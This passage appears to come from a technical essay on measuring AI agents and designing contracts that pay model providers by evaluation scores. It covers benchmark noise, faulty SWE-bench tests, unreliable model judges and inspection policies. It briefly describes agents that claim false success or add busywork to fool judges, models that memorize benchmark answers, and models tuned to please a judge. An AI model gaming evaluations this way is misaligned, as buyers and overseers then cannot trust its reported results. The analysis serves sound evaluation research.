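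Reruns often account for more of the variation in scores than differences between tasks or systems. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, reruns accounted for 40–80% of the variance in scores from model judges and 53–100% in scores from fixed rules. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes 39.4% of the variance on three pooled tasks to differences between agent configurations and the rest to reruns. The share from configurations rises to 46.1% after excluding runs in which the agent never made a genuine attempt.

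Averages hide much of this instability. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index, but half of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. A provider would bear little risk if its pay depended on the index, but a great deal if it were paid for each scenario passed.

How much noise remains also depends on the comparison. The standard error of a pass rate of 34.4% over 500 independent tasks is 2.1 points. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues had this pass rate and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between reruns, so reruns produced about half the variance and the choice of tasks the other half. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much a buyer can remove by giving two models the same questions and averaging several answers to each. HumanEval, an older set of 164 programming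 problems, illustrates the effect:

| Comparison of two models at about 50% accuracy | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate error bars, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Same questions compared, one answer each | 8 points |
| Same questions compared, many answers each | 2–4 points |

Pairing works because the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability. A buyer with only one provider can use the same method by running a reference model on the tasks and paying for the difference in performance. This is relative performance evaluation without a rival who could collude with the provider, and the buyer can average out random variation in the reference model's results by running it many times.

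Agent benchmarks have a further source of noise that more tasks cannot remove. A model acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and some models suit some scaffolds better than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how consistently 22 benchmarks rank models. With n tasks and a scaffolds, they define reliability as

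σ_M²/(σ_M² + σ_MT²/n + σ_MS²/a + σ_e²/(n·a))

where σ_M² is the variance in overall quality between models. The terms σ_MT² and σ_MS² measure how much a model's relative standing depends on the task and the scaffold, and σ_e² is everything else. Adding tasks does nothing to σ_MS²/a. The benchmarks ranked complete systems, meaning a model with its scaffold, with a reliability of 0.94–0.99. For the models themselves, the range was 0.15–0.84, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have added less than 0.10.

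How a buyer can use a score depends on whether the provider chooses the scaffold. If the provider builds the whole system, a good scaffold is part of its effort, and the buyer can use the score as it stands. If the buyer supplies the scaffold and wants to know which model ran, the fit between the scaffold and the model is noise. High reliability doesn't show that a score responds to effort, because the systems on a leaderboard differ mainly in ability. Hardy and colleagues count one model at two reasoning settings as two models, so the variance they measure between models mixes ability with effort.

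Some direct evidence supports judging a measure by its ratio of sensitivity to noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined how often a benchmark's ranking of small models, trained on 25 different collections of text, matched its ranking of larger models trained on the same collections. It defined signal as the spread of scores across models and noise as the variation between the last few checkpoints of a training run. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the rankings matched, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. Removing more than half of the questions made some benchmarks more reliable, because the remaining questions had a better ratio. The study tested small language models rather than agents, so it supports using the ratio more than it supports any particular threshold.

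### Tests that reject good work or accept bad work

Repeating an evaluation does not correct a faulty test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France. It always accepts an answer that says Paris is not the capital. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) separates two requirements: an agent should succeed at the task only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success only if the agent succeeded.

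OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many grading failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

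OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed for its audit, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the remaining tasks may contain flaws that the audit did not look for. A flawed test lowers a score only when it rejects a correct solution that an agent submits. When software maintainers recruited by the research organisation METR reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks. This small sample suggests that many of the failed patches were wrong.

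OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but has since withdrawn the recommendation. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate review, with five engineers per task, identified 34.1%. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Another audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are impossible to solve as written.

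Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lax have different effects on a contract. Suppose 30% of the tasks given to evaluator B are faulty, and that the faults affect the good and the cheap model equally:

| Faulty tasks | Good model passes | Cheap model passes | Tasks to detect the gap | Bonus | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 21 | $2.50 | $1.75 |
| 30% reject everything | 49% | 21% | 42 | $3.57 | $1.75 |
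| 30% accept everything | 79% | 51% | 42 | $3.57 | $2.82 |

Either fault in the tests, rejecting everything or accepting everything, doubles the number of tasks needed to detect the cheap model. Tests that reject everything reduce both pass rates in the same proportion, so motivating a risk-neutral provider with limited liability costs no more, although the bonus has to be larger. Tests that accept everything also reward the cheap model, which raises the expected payment by 61%. But if the contractor dislikes risk and accepts fines, tests that reject everything are the worse problem. With the earlier figures for effort and risk aversion, compensation for risk would be about $0.16 per task with those tests and $0.11 with tests that accept everything.

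### Scores near the ceiling and small sets of hard tasks

A benchmark can lose sensitivity as models improve, even if its tests stay the same. If the good model passes 98% of tasks and the cheap one 97%, detecting the difference takes about 3,800 tasks per version. A buyer that cannot impose fines would have to offer a $100 bonus per pass to cover the good model's extra cost of $1 per task, and would pay $98 per task on average. Pass rates of 3% and 2% require the same number of tasks and the same bonus, but the average payment is only $3. Such a buyer would therefore pay much less using a test that is far too hard than one that is far too easy.

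Faulty tasks can keep the highest score an honest agent can reach well below 100%. If agents could pass the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified only by luck or memorization, an honest agent could score at most about 84%. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, which left little room for further effort to raise it.

Memorization makes the remaining progress harder to interpret. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of its tasks are broken, the top model must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests,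 good guesses or memorization.

Harder benchmarks avoid the ceiling but usually have fewer tasks. SWE-bench Verified Mini, one of the sets that Hardy and colleagues analysed, has 50 tasks, and AssistantBench, which tests web research, has 33. With 50 tasks per version and pass rates near 50%, an unpaired comparison reliably detects only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more. Such a comparison would detect the cheap model with evaluator B, but not with evaluator A.

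Wang argues that the usual statistics apply even to very hard tasks once models solve some tasks in a set and fail others. By his rule of thumb, two models with pass rates near 50% on 100 tasks must differ by about 10 points before the difference is significant. He accepts that a single success is convincing on a famous unsolved problem, which no agent could solve by chance. He suggests getting more information from each hard task, as an interviewer does by following a candidate's reasoning, because a pass or a fail is very little to learn from hours of an agent's work.

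### Model judges

A model judge can mark work that no fixed test covers, but its errors reduce sensitivity. Suppose one model solves 70% of tasks and a cheaper one 40%. A judge that accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work would pass them 69% and 48% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21 and the number of tasks needed to detect it rises from 40 to 83. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of customer-transaction agents, recommends correcting scores for a judge's known error rates. Here the share of correct work is

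(observed pass rate − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2)

The correction removes the bias from the average, but it magnifies the noise as much as the gap, so a contract based on the corrected score is no better than one based on the original.

A more serious problem, identified in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), is that a judge's error rates may differ between agents. If the cheap model's mistakes were more persuasive and the judge accepted 40% of them, the cheap model would pass 60% of the time. The gap between the two models' pass rates would fall to 9 points, and a correction based on the old error rates would estimate that 57% of the cheap model's work was correct, when the true figure is 40%. A buyer therefore has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts on both models' work.

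Raw agreement with experts or fixed rules can mislead. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a rule-based checker and a model judge each assessed whether 1,917 answers from AI agents were supported by the results of the agents' searches and other tools. They agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but the checker approved 20.9% and the judge 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09.

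Kappa varies widely with the judge and the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and reported values on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) found values of 0.84–0.92 against human raters when the judge had notes listing what a successful agent should achieve. It counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which inflates these values, but written criteria probably do help.

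Judges do much worse when an agent wrongly claims success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models with several prompts on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It measured how often a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would score 0.50. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, and giving one judge the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to treat a long series of actions as evidence that the job was done, even when the agent had changed nothing. An agent could exploit this by adding busywork, so the error is particularly damaging in a measure of effort.

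Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no preference for longer answers in any of its judges on one set of conversations. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers and found that three judges favoured the padded version, by 0.24 to 0.44 on its scale, while a Claude model favoured the shorter one by 0.12. The tests measured length bias in different ways, and neither justifies assuming that a new judge is free of it.

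*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 931 runs of phone-operating agents and found that misjudging 10–15% of runs can substantially change how agents rank. Some judges erred mostly by rejecting good work, others by accepting bad work. Lenient judges are the greater risk to a buyer that pays only for passes, for the same reason that lax tests cost it more than strict ones.

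### Human review and process traces

Experts can notice problems that no test covers, but they disagree even about acceptable work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After METR adjusted for this, the agents' approval rate was still 24 percentage points below their test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

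These agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after a review. From older to newer models, approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and most of the difference disappeared when METR looked only at the best models of their time. It is therefore unclear whether human review is less sensitive than unit tests to the choice of model.

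A process trace, the record of what an agent did at each step, can reveal faults that do not show in the result. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in the runs of a scripted customer-support agent. Some errors did not change the agent's final reply. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of the runs with these errors, depending on the type of error, but it flagged the matching error-free runs just as often because the text it read was identical. Its sensitivity to these errors was therefore zero, though a buyer who knew only the rate at which it caught errors would have thought it useful. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these errors and none of 100 clean runs.

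Real agents produce messier records than a scripted one. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) used records of research agents' work to score how well they form and test ideas. On six of its ten scores, two different agents differed on average by at most 0.04 more than two runs of the same agent did. Most of the noise again came from the agents rather than the judge, which usually changed its count of relevant events by only one or two when it scored the same record twice.

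Blank cells in the table mark properties that none of these studies measured.

| Evaluator | Sensitivity | Noise | Cost | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | A larger model added 0.87 standard deviations on the flight task | Standard deviation of 0.7–1.8 points between reruns of SWE-bench Verified | Audits needed five or more engineers per task | Reject some correct code and accept some that maintainers would refuse |
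| Model judges | Zero for errors that leave the judge's input unchanged | Rescoring a record changed a count by one or two | | Length, in a direction that varies by model; long series of actions |
| Human review | | Maintainers approved 68% of patches already accepted once | Hourly pay for experts | |
| Process traces | Step-by-step checks caught all planted errors in a scripted test | Agents often differ little more than reruns do | | |

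## Can a buyer secure the better model by paying for scores?

Under a fixed price per token, a provider earns the same revenue per token whichever model it runs, so it profits by substituting a cheaper one. Saig and colleagues (2024) estimate the energy cost of Llama 2, an open model family, at $0.64 per million tokens for the 70-billion-parameter version and $0.18 for the 7-billion-parameter version. If the price were $1 per million tokens, a provider that sold the larger model but secretly ran the smaller one would raise its margin from 36 cents to 82 cents. It would lose little revenue, because the smaller model's answers were only 4% shorter on average.

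Changing the unit of sale does not solve this. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) study a different problem with pay-per-token pricing, which is that providers can overstate the number of tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in many ways, so a provider whose model produced "Damascus" as two tokens could bill for four. They prove that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport. But a cheap model that writes as many characters as a good one would still earn the same revenue, so the client has to pay for something that depends on quality.

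The buyer may not be free to pay for scores. In contract theory, the principal (here, the buyer) usually designs the contract, but Artola Velasco and colleagues note that language model providers set the pricing rule themselves. Saig and colleagues (2026) see two ways around this. A large buyer, such as a healthcare company, could negotiate its own terms, or a provider could offer payment by results to win customers.

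### Payment as a hypothesis test

In the 2024 model, the provider's actions are the AI models it could run, and the outcomes are the scores an evaluator might give. All the client knows about the costs is that the target model costs at most b more than any alternative. A contract is cost-robust if it makes the target model worthwhile for every set of costs within that bound.

Let B be the largest payment in the contract, and write the payment after score j as B·ψⱼ, where ψⱼ lies between 0 and 1. The numbers ψⱼ can then serve as a statistical test of which model ran, with ψⱼ the probability of concluding, after score j, that it was the target. TP is the probability of that conclusion when the target did run, and FP is the probability when a cheaper model ran instead. These two probabilities play the same part as the pass rates of a pass-or-fail evaluator, and the client has to assume that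 the difference in cost could be as large as b. By the earlier reasoning about bonuses, and since TP = 1 − FN, where FN is the chance of failing to recognise the target, the smallest maximum payment that works is

B = b/(TP − FP) = b/(1 − (FP + FN))

and the expected payment is

B·TP = b/(1 − FP/TP)

Every contract without negative payments can be written as B·ψ, where ψ is a hypothesis test, so finding the best contract means finding the best test. A client minimizes its maximum payment by using the test with the smallest sum of error rates, and its average payment by using the test with the smallest FP/TP ratio. Saig and colleagues connected contracts to hypothesis tests in their 2023 paper on outsourced classifiers, and the 2024 paper extends the connection to unknown costs.

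For evaluator A, where FP is 0.6 and FN is 0.2, a bound of $1 gives a bonus of $1/(1 − 0.8) = $5 and an expected payment of $1/(1 − 0.6/0.8) = $4. Both amounts are proportional to the bound b, so a client that allows for a difference of $2 when the true one is $1 pays twice as much as it needs to.

### Several cheaper models

When the provider has several cheaper models, FP is the error rate for the one the test is most likely to mistake for the target. Suppose the provider in the example also has a middle model that passes evaluator A 70% of the time and saves it $0.30 per task. If the client knew this, a $5 bonus would still be enough, because deterring the cheap model takes $1/0.2 = $5 and deterring the middle one takes only $0.30/0.1 = $3. A client that knows only the $1 bound has to allow for the middle model saving the full dollar, so it offers $1/0.1 = $10, and its average payment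 doubles from $4 to $8.

Saig and colleagues prove a limit on this overpayment. If every alternative saves the provider between a and b compared with the target, the cost-robust contract's maximum payment is at most b/a times the lowest maximum possible when the buyer knows the costs. In the example, the limit is 3.3 times and the actual ratio is 2. The guarantee is weak when one alternative costs almost as much as the target, because a is then close to zero.

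Providers can also mix models. For the contract with the lowest maximum payment, B equals b divided by the total variation distance between the target's scores and those of the closest mixture of cheaper models. For a pass-or-fail evaluator, this distance is the gap in pass rates. If some mixture has the same score distribution as the target at a lower cost, no contract based on the scores can induce the provider to use the target. Suppose a judge passes the good model 70% of the time, a small model 50%, and a model tuned to please the judge 90%. A provider that splits its tasks evenly between the last two also passes 70% of the time, and if that is cheaper, the client cannot reward the good model without rewarding the mixture equally. This problem cannot arise if the target has the highest average score.

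A contract based on the best test may pay for a middling score but not for a higher one, or require a coin toss at some scores. Neither problem arises if the scores have the monotone likelihood ratio property, meaning that the higher the score, the more likely it is to have come from a costlier model rather than a cheaper one. The contract with the lowest maximum payment then pays the full amount for every score above a threshold and nothing below it, while the contract with the lowest average payment pays only for the top score.

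Some clients already have an arrangement that resembles a threshold contract. Saig and colleagues mention services that let a dissatisfied user regenerate an answer for free, so the user in effect pays only for answers above some standard. When the scores lack the monotone property, the best contract of this all-or-nothing kind is computationally hard to find in general, but the best contract with unrestricted payments is still easy to compute.

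### What the contracts would have cost

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and three sizes of CodeLlama (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). The pass rates come from *Code Llama* (2023), the paper that introduced the models. The costs are estimated from energy use at $0.183, $0.24 and $0.64 per million tokens, with the last figure extrapolated from Llama 2. Because the models date from 2023, the dollar amounts are now mainly of historical interest.

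The table recomputes the contracts from these figures. In both cases the 13-billion model determines the payment. Amounts are per million tokens.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 13-billion model passes | 36.0% | 47.0% |
| 70-billion model passes | 53.0% | 62.4% |
| Payment for a pass, costs known | $2.35 | $2.60 |
| Payment for a pass, costs unknown | $2.69 | $2.97 |
| Average payment, costs unknown | $1.42 | $1.85 |

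MBPP is easier than HumanEval but needs a higher payment, because the two models' pass rates differ by 15.4 points on MBPP and 17 points on HumanEval. Saig and colleagues conclude that the payment depends on the difference between pass rates and not on their level. This is true of the payment per pass, which is only 10% higher on MBPP, but not of the average payment, which is 30% higher because models pass more often on the easier benchmark.

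The comparison between the benchmarks is less certain than the principle behind it. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its 17-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points if the two models' results are independent. The 1.6-point difference between the two benchmarks' gaps could therefore easily be chance. Sampling error this large could also make the contract fail. If the true gap on HumanEval were 12 points, a payment of $2.69 would give the provider only $0.32 more for running the 70-billion-parameter model. It would save $0.40 by running the 13-billion-parameter model, so it would switch.

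Not knowing the costs raised the required payment by 14.7% on HumanEval and 14.9% on MBPP. This increase comes almost entirely from the prices of these models. A client that knows the costs has to offset a saving of $0.40, while a client that knows only the range has to allow for $0.46, about 15% more. If the 13-billion model had cost $0.50 instead of $0.24, the increase on MBPP would have been 36%. The 15% figure therefore doesn't predict the increase in a market with a different range of models.

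The second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers of three Llama 2 chat models from 1 to 10. The contracts in the table never pay less for a higher score. The amounts are again per million tokens.

| Aim of the contract | Average payment, costs known | Average payment, costs unknown | Largest payment, costs known | Largest payment, costs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
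| Lowest average payment | $4.19 | $4.82 | $10.60 | $12.20 |
| Lowest maximum payment | $4.73 | $5.48 | $6.16 | $6.63 |

The contract with the lowest average payment pays only for the best scores. The contract with the lowest maximum payment pays nothing for the worst scores, a base amount for middling scores and more for the best. This second contract costs the client about 14% more on average, but it nearly halves the largest payment and cuts the standard deviation of pay from about $6 to $1.83. A small contractor might well accept the second contract and refuse the first.

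When the client doesn't know the costs, the lowest average payment again rises by 15%. The paper reports an increase of only 1.7% in the lowest maximum payment, in both the table and the text, but its entries, 6.16 and 6.63, imply an increase of 7.6%. The 1.7% is probably a mistake. An increase of 7.6% is still modest, but it weakens the claim that unknown costs hardly matter to a client worried about its largest payment.

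Under these contracts, the client pays an average of $4.82 to offset a saving of at most $0.46, because the judge barely distinguishes the models. The published payments imply that about 39% of the largest model's answers earn the payment, and about 36% of a smaller model's. By the earlier approximation for pass-or-fail tests, detecting a gap this small would take about 2,600 answers per model, far more than MT-Bench provides.

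The contracts become more fragile if they can pay less for a higher score than for a lower one. The lowest average payment with unknown costs then falls to $0.92, but the largest payment rises to $73.40. These numbers are consistent with a payment earned by about one in 80 of the largest model's answers and one in 160 of a smaller model's. On a benchmark of this size, the whole incentive depends on roughly one answer, so a client could not rely on such a contract with new prompts. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks cover a narrower range of prompts than real clients send, and they leave contracts learned from data to future work. Later papers let the client pay to inspect some answers more closely, or leave the contract early.

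### Choosing the model and the number of tokens

A provider can run the promised model and still skimp by stopping it early. The contract studied by Sreenivas and Larson, which pays the provider a share α of the output's value, has to govern both choices. Their accuracy curve gets one addition here. A reasoning model may spend many tokens before it can answer anything, so accuracy is zero up to a burn-in of x₀ tokens and then follows

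q(x) = M(1 − e^(−k(x − x₀)))

M, k and c keep their earlier meanings (ceiling, speed and cost per token), and τ stands for c/(Mk), the lowest share at which another token can pay for itself. If the provider uses this model, its best budget is

x = x₀ + ln(α/τ)/k

which gives an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α) and a profit of

U(α) = M·[α − τ − τ·ln(α/τ)] − c·x₀

The provider calculates this profit for each model and runs the more profitable one. If the cheaper model has the lower τ, the provider uses it at low shares and may switch to the stronger model at the share where the two profits are equal. With burn-in, there is no general formula for that share, so Sreenivas and Larson find it numerically.

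They fitted the curves to open models on two benchmarks: 2,962 competition mathematics problems from MATH and the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, which covers many disciplines. Each model answered every question once, and its accuracy at a given token budget is the percentage of questions it answered correctly within that budget. The table shows the fit for two Llama 3.2 models on MATH. A cost of 0.005 means that 200 tokens cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the client. The last two rows follow from the formulas at a share of 0.367, the predicted point of the switch.

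| | Model with 1 billion parameters | Model with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling M | 50% | 82% |
| Speed k | 0.00529 | 0.00473 |
| Burn-in x₀ | 134 tokens | 177 tokens |
| Cost per token | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Tokens used at the switch | 695 | 592 |
| Accuracy at the switch | 47% | 70% |

At the switch, a small increase in the share raises accuracy by 23 points while the number of tokens falls by about 100. A client that judged effort by token count would wrongly conclude that effort had fallen.

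If the client could specify the stronger model, the best share for it to offer the provider would be √τ, or 0.23, and it would keep the equivalent of 49 points of accuracy after paying. But at that share, the provider runs the weaker model. To get the stronger one, the client has to offer 0.367, which leaves it with about 45 points. That is still more than the 37 it could keep by accepting the weaker model and offering the best share for that model.

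In other pairings, the client's offer doesn't affect which model runs. On MATH, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters has a ceiling of 75%, compared with 50% for the smaller Llama model, but it needs almost 1,000 tokens before its first correct answers. When its tokens cost 50% more than Llama's, the predicted switching share is 1.33, which is more than the output's whole value. Even a client that owned both models and paid for the computation itself would do better with Llama, so moral hazard is not the cause.

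A provider can also prefer the model with the higher price per token. In one pairing on MATH, a Gemma 4 model costs 50% more per token than the same DeepSeek model, but it reaches high accuracy with so many fewer tokens that the provider prefers it at every share high enough to make the work worthwhile. Price per token is therefore an unreliable guide to which model a provider will be tempted to substitute.

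### How close did learned behaviour come to the prediction?

Sreenivas and Larson then replaced the perfectly informed provider with a learning algorithm. In each of 2,000 rounds, the algorithm received a random share, chose a model and one of 21 token budgets, and observed its profit on 16 questions. The table compares the predicted switching share with the one the algorithm learned, for pairs of models from the same family.

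| Pair | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5 and 7 billion | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |

Across both benchmarks, ten of the 14 pairings had a switching point, and in all ten the learned switching point was within 16% of the predicted one. In the other four, the algorithm correctly settled on a single model. A second algorithm, acting as the client, tried 21 different shares over 3,000 rounds against the trained provider and ended close to the best one.

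The errors still matter to a client that offers exactly the predicted share. A client that offered 0.367 for mathematics would have got the weaker Llama model, because the trained provider did not switch until 0.409. Offering somewhat more than the predicted share would be safer but more expensive. The client also needs a separate estimate for each kind of work, because even with identical token costs, the provider switches between the two DeepSeek models at 0.73 on MATH and at 0.31 on MMLU-Pro.

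These experiments are better evidence for the calculation than for how providers behave. Sreenivas and Larson set the stronger model's cost separately for each pairing, mostly so that a switching point would exist, and they gave the provider's algorithm the two terms in the profit formula, α and ln α, as inputs. A simpler algorithm without those inputs showed similar trends but needed more rounds. They also had three larger language models play the provider. All three chose the stronger Llama model more often as the share rose, but two chose it too often at low shares, and all three used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

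The model also assumes that the client observes output quality, which an evaluator measures imperfectly. Suppose the client of the two Llama models has to rely on the judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. The expected score is then 0.2 + 0.7·q, so each extra point of accuracy raises it by only 0.7 points. To give the provider the same incentive as a 0.367 share of true quality, the client has to pay 0.367/0.7 = 0.52 of the score, including the part that wrong answers earn. The client then keeps about 34 points instead of 45. With the same judge, it would keep just under 34 with the weaker model, so the judge's errors remove nearly all of the client's gain from securing the better one.

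## How much evaluation is worth buying, and when should it stop?

A more careful judge would recover much of what the client loses to scoring errors with the two Llama models, but careful judges cost money. Suppose evaluator A is free, evaluator B charges a fee for each task, their errors are independent, and the good model again costs the provider an extra $1. With A alone, the buyer pays an average of $4 per task. If the buyer uses both and pays a bonus only when both pass the work, the good model earns the bonus 56% of the time and the cheap model 18%, so the expected payment falls to $1.47. B is worth adding if its fee is less than the $2.53 it saves.

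The buyer can do better by running B only on work that passes A. The provider earns nothing for work that fails A, regardless of B's result, so paying to run B on it is a waste. Skipping those checks cuts the evaluation bill by a fifth without changing the provider's incentives, and makes B worth buying at any fee up to $3.16.

Saig and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement an adaptive contract. It sets out in advance which results of a free first evaluation lead to a paid inspection and what the provider earns in each case.

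The economists who first studied this idea favoured inspecting bad results. Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, found that in a variety of settings the principal should investigate only when output falls below a critical level. His result probably differs from the example because his agent, unlike the provider, dislikes risk, which makes it valuable to investigate and clear an agent who worked hard but was unlucky.

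Inspection can also use up everything the client stands to gain. In an example from Saig and colleagues, good work is worth 2 to the client and costs the provider 1, so it creates a surplus of 1. Careless work is worth nothing and costs nothing. The free signal is the same in both cases, but the client can pay 1 to learn which kind of work it received. To get good work, the client must pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, which leaves it with 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. When output is visible for free, by contrast, paying the provider a simple share of it always leaves the client with something.

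### When can the buyer find the best contract?

Once the buyer has decided which results of the first evaluation to inspect, finding the cheapest payments is a routine calculation. Deciding what to inspect is harder, because each additional possible result doubles the number of inspection policies. Saig and colleagues give two cases in which a computer can find the best contract quickly. In the first, the provider chooses from a small, fixed number of models. In the second, the results of the two evaluations are independent for any given model, higher scores always point towards costlier models, and the buyer wants the costliest one. In this second case, the best contract needs to pay for only one combination of first result and inspection result.

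Outside these cases, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. It remains NP-hard even if the client would accept a contract within any fixed factor of the best. The proof treats each first result as a point and each of the supplier's shortcuts as a line between two points. The client can detect a shortcut only by inspecting one of the two results it connects, so the client needs the smallest set of points that touches every line, a classic hard problem. This matters little if the supplier chooses among three models, but it could matter if the supplier routes requests through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers roughly 400.

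### Two case studies

Saig and colleagues calculated adaptive contracts from two public datasets. One of them, AlpacaEval, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. The provider could run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o, all now old. The client could see for free whether an answer reached 250 characters, and could buy a human comparison with the reference answer for 30 cents. The researchers assumed that an answer preferred to the reference was worth $2.

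| Model | Cost per answer | Short answers | Short answers preferred | Long answers preferred | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03¢ | 21% | 22% | 5% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.03¢ | 10% | 39% | 44% | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47¢ | 11% | 46% | 55% | $1.08 |

Payment based only on answer length cannot get the provider to run GPT-4o, because the provider could produce the same share of short answers for much less money by sending one prompt in 11 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the rest to GPT-4o Mini. Buying a comparison for every answer would get the provider to run GPT-4o, but it costs 30 cents and GPT-4o adds only 20 cents of value. A client that cannot adapt therefore does best by settling for GPT-4o Mini.

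Under the best adaptive contract, the client buys a comparison only for short answers. The client pays 47 cents for a short answer that people prefer to the reference and 3 cents for any long answer. On average, the client spends about 5 cents on pay and about 3 cents on comparisons, which leaves it with $1.00, 14% more than under the closest non-adaptive contract. The provider earns about ten times its cost.

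The size of this gain is uncertain. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90% of the samples, and in those the gain ranged from 1.5% to 21%. They acknowledge that the contract also depends on the provider not adjusting the length of its answers. If GPT-4o Mini kept its 39% success rate while answering every prompt briefly, the provider would earn 18 cents per answer, more than three times what it earns by honestly using GPT-4o.

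The other case study uses SWE-bench pass rates for six OpenAI models. GPT-5 passes 65% of tests, and GPT-5 mini passes 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. The client wants GPT-5, starts with two tests and can then buy eight more. As the price of a test rises, the best policy changes from inspecting after two passes to inspecting after two failures, and finally to never inspecting. Recomputing the contracts from the published pass rates and costs shows why. Amounts are in units where running GPT-5 costs 140.

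| Inspect after | Share of cases inspected | Average payment | Size of a single payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 42% | 216 | 16,081 |
| Two failures | 12% | 379 | 97,136 |
| Neither | 0% | 797 | 1,887 |

Inspecting only after two failures costs less than inspecting only after two passes, because two failures are rarer. But the provider is then paid only if it fails both of the first two tests and passes the other eight. A buyer would struggle to explain that contract, and a provider that could fail tests on purpose would exploit it.

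When each test costs 125, Saig and colleagues find that it is best to plan three tests in the first round and 17 in the second. By the same calculation, this reduces the total cost to about 660, compared with 928 for the best contract with a single round. The saving comes from an even stranger contract, under which the client buys the 17 tests only if the first three all fail, and pays the provider only if all 17 then pass. GPT-5 would earn the payment about once in 35,000 attempts, and the payment would be nearly 49,000 times the cost of running GPT-5. The result is correct for a provider that cares only about averages and a client with unlimited funds, but it is poor guidance on how many tests a real client should buy.

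Saig and colleagues also considered correlated test results. It was still optimal to inspect after only one kind of first result, but the total cost rose with the correlation.

### Inspecting at random

A client can save on inspections by inspecting only a random sample of jobs. In the example where inspection uses up the whole surplus, suppose the client inspects one job in ten and pays 10 if the inspected work is good. The provider still expects to earn 1 for good work, so its incentive is unchanged, but inspections cost 0.1 per job on average and the client keeps 0.9. If the client inspects one job in 100 and pays 100, it keeps 0.99.

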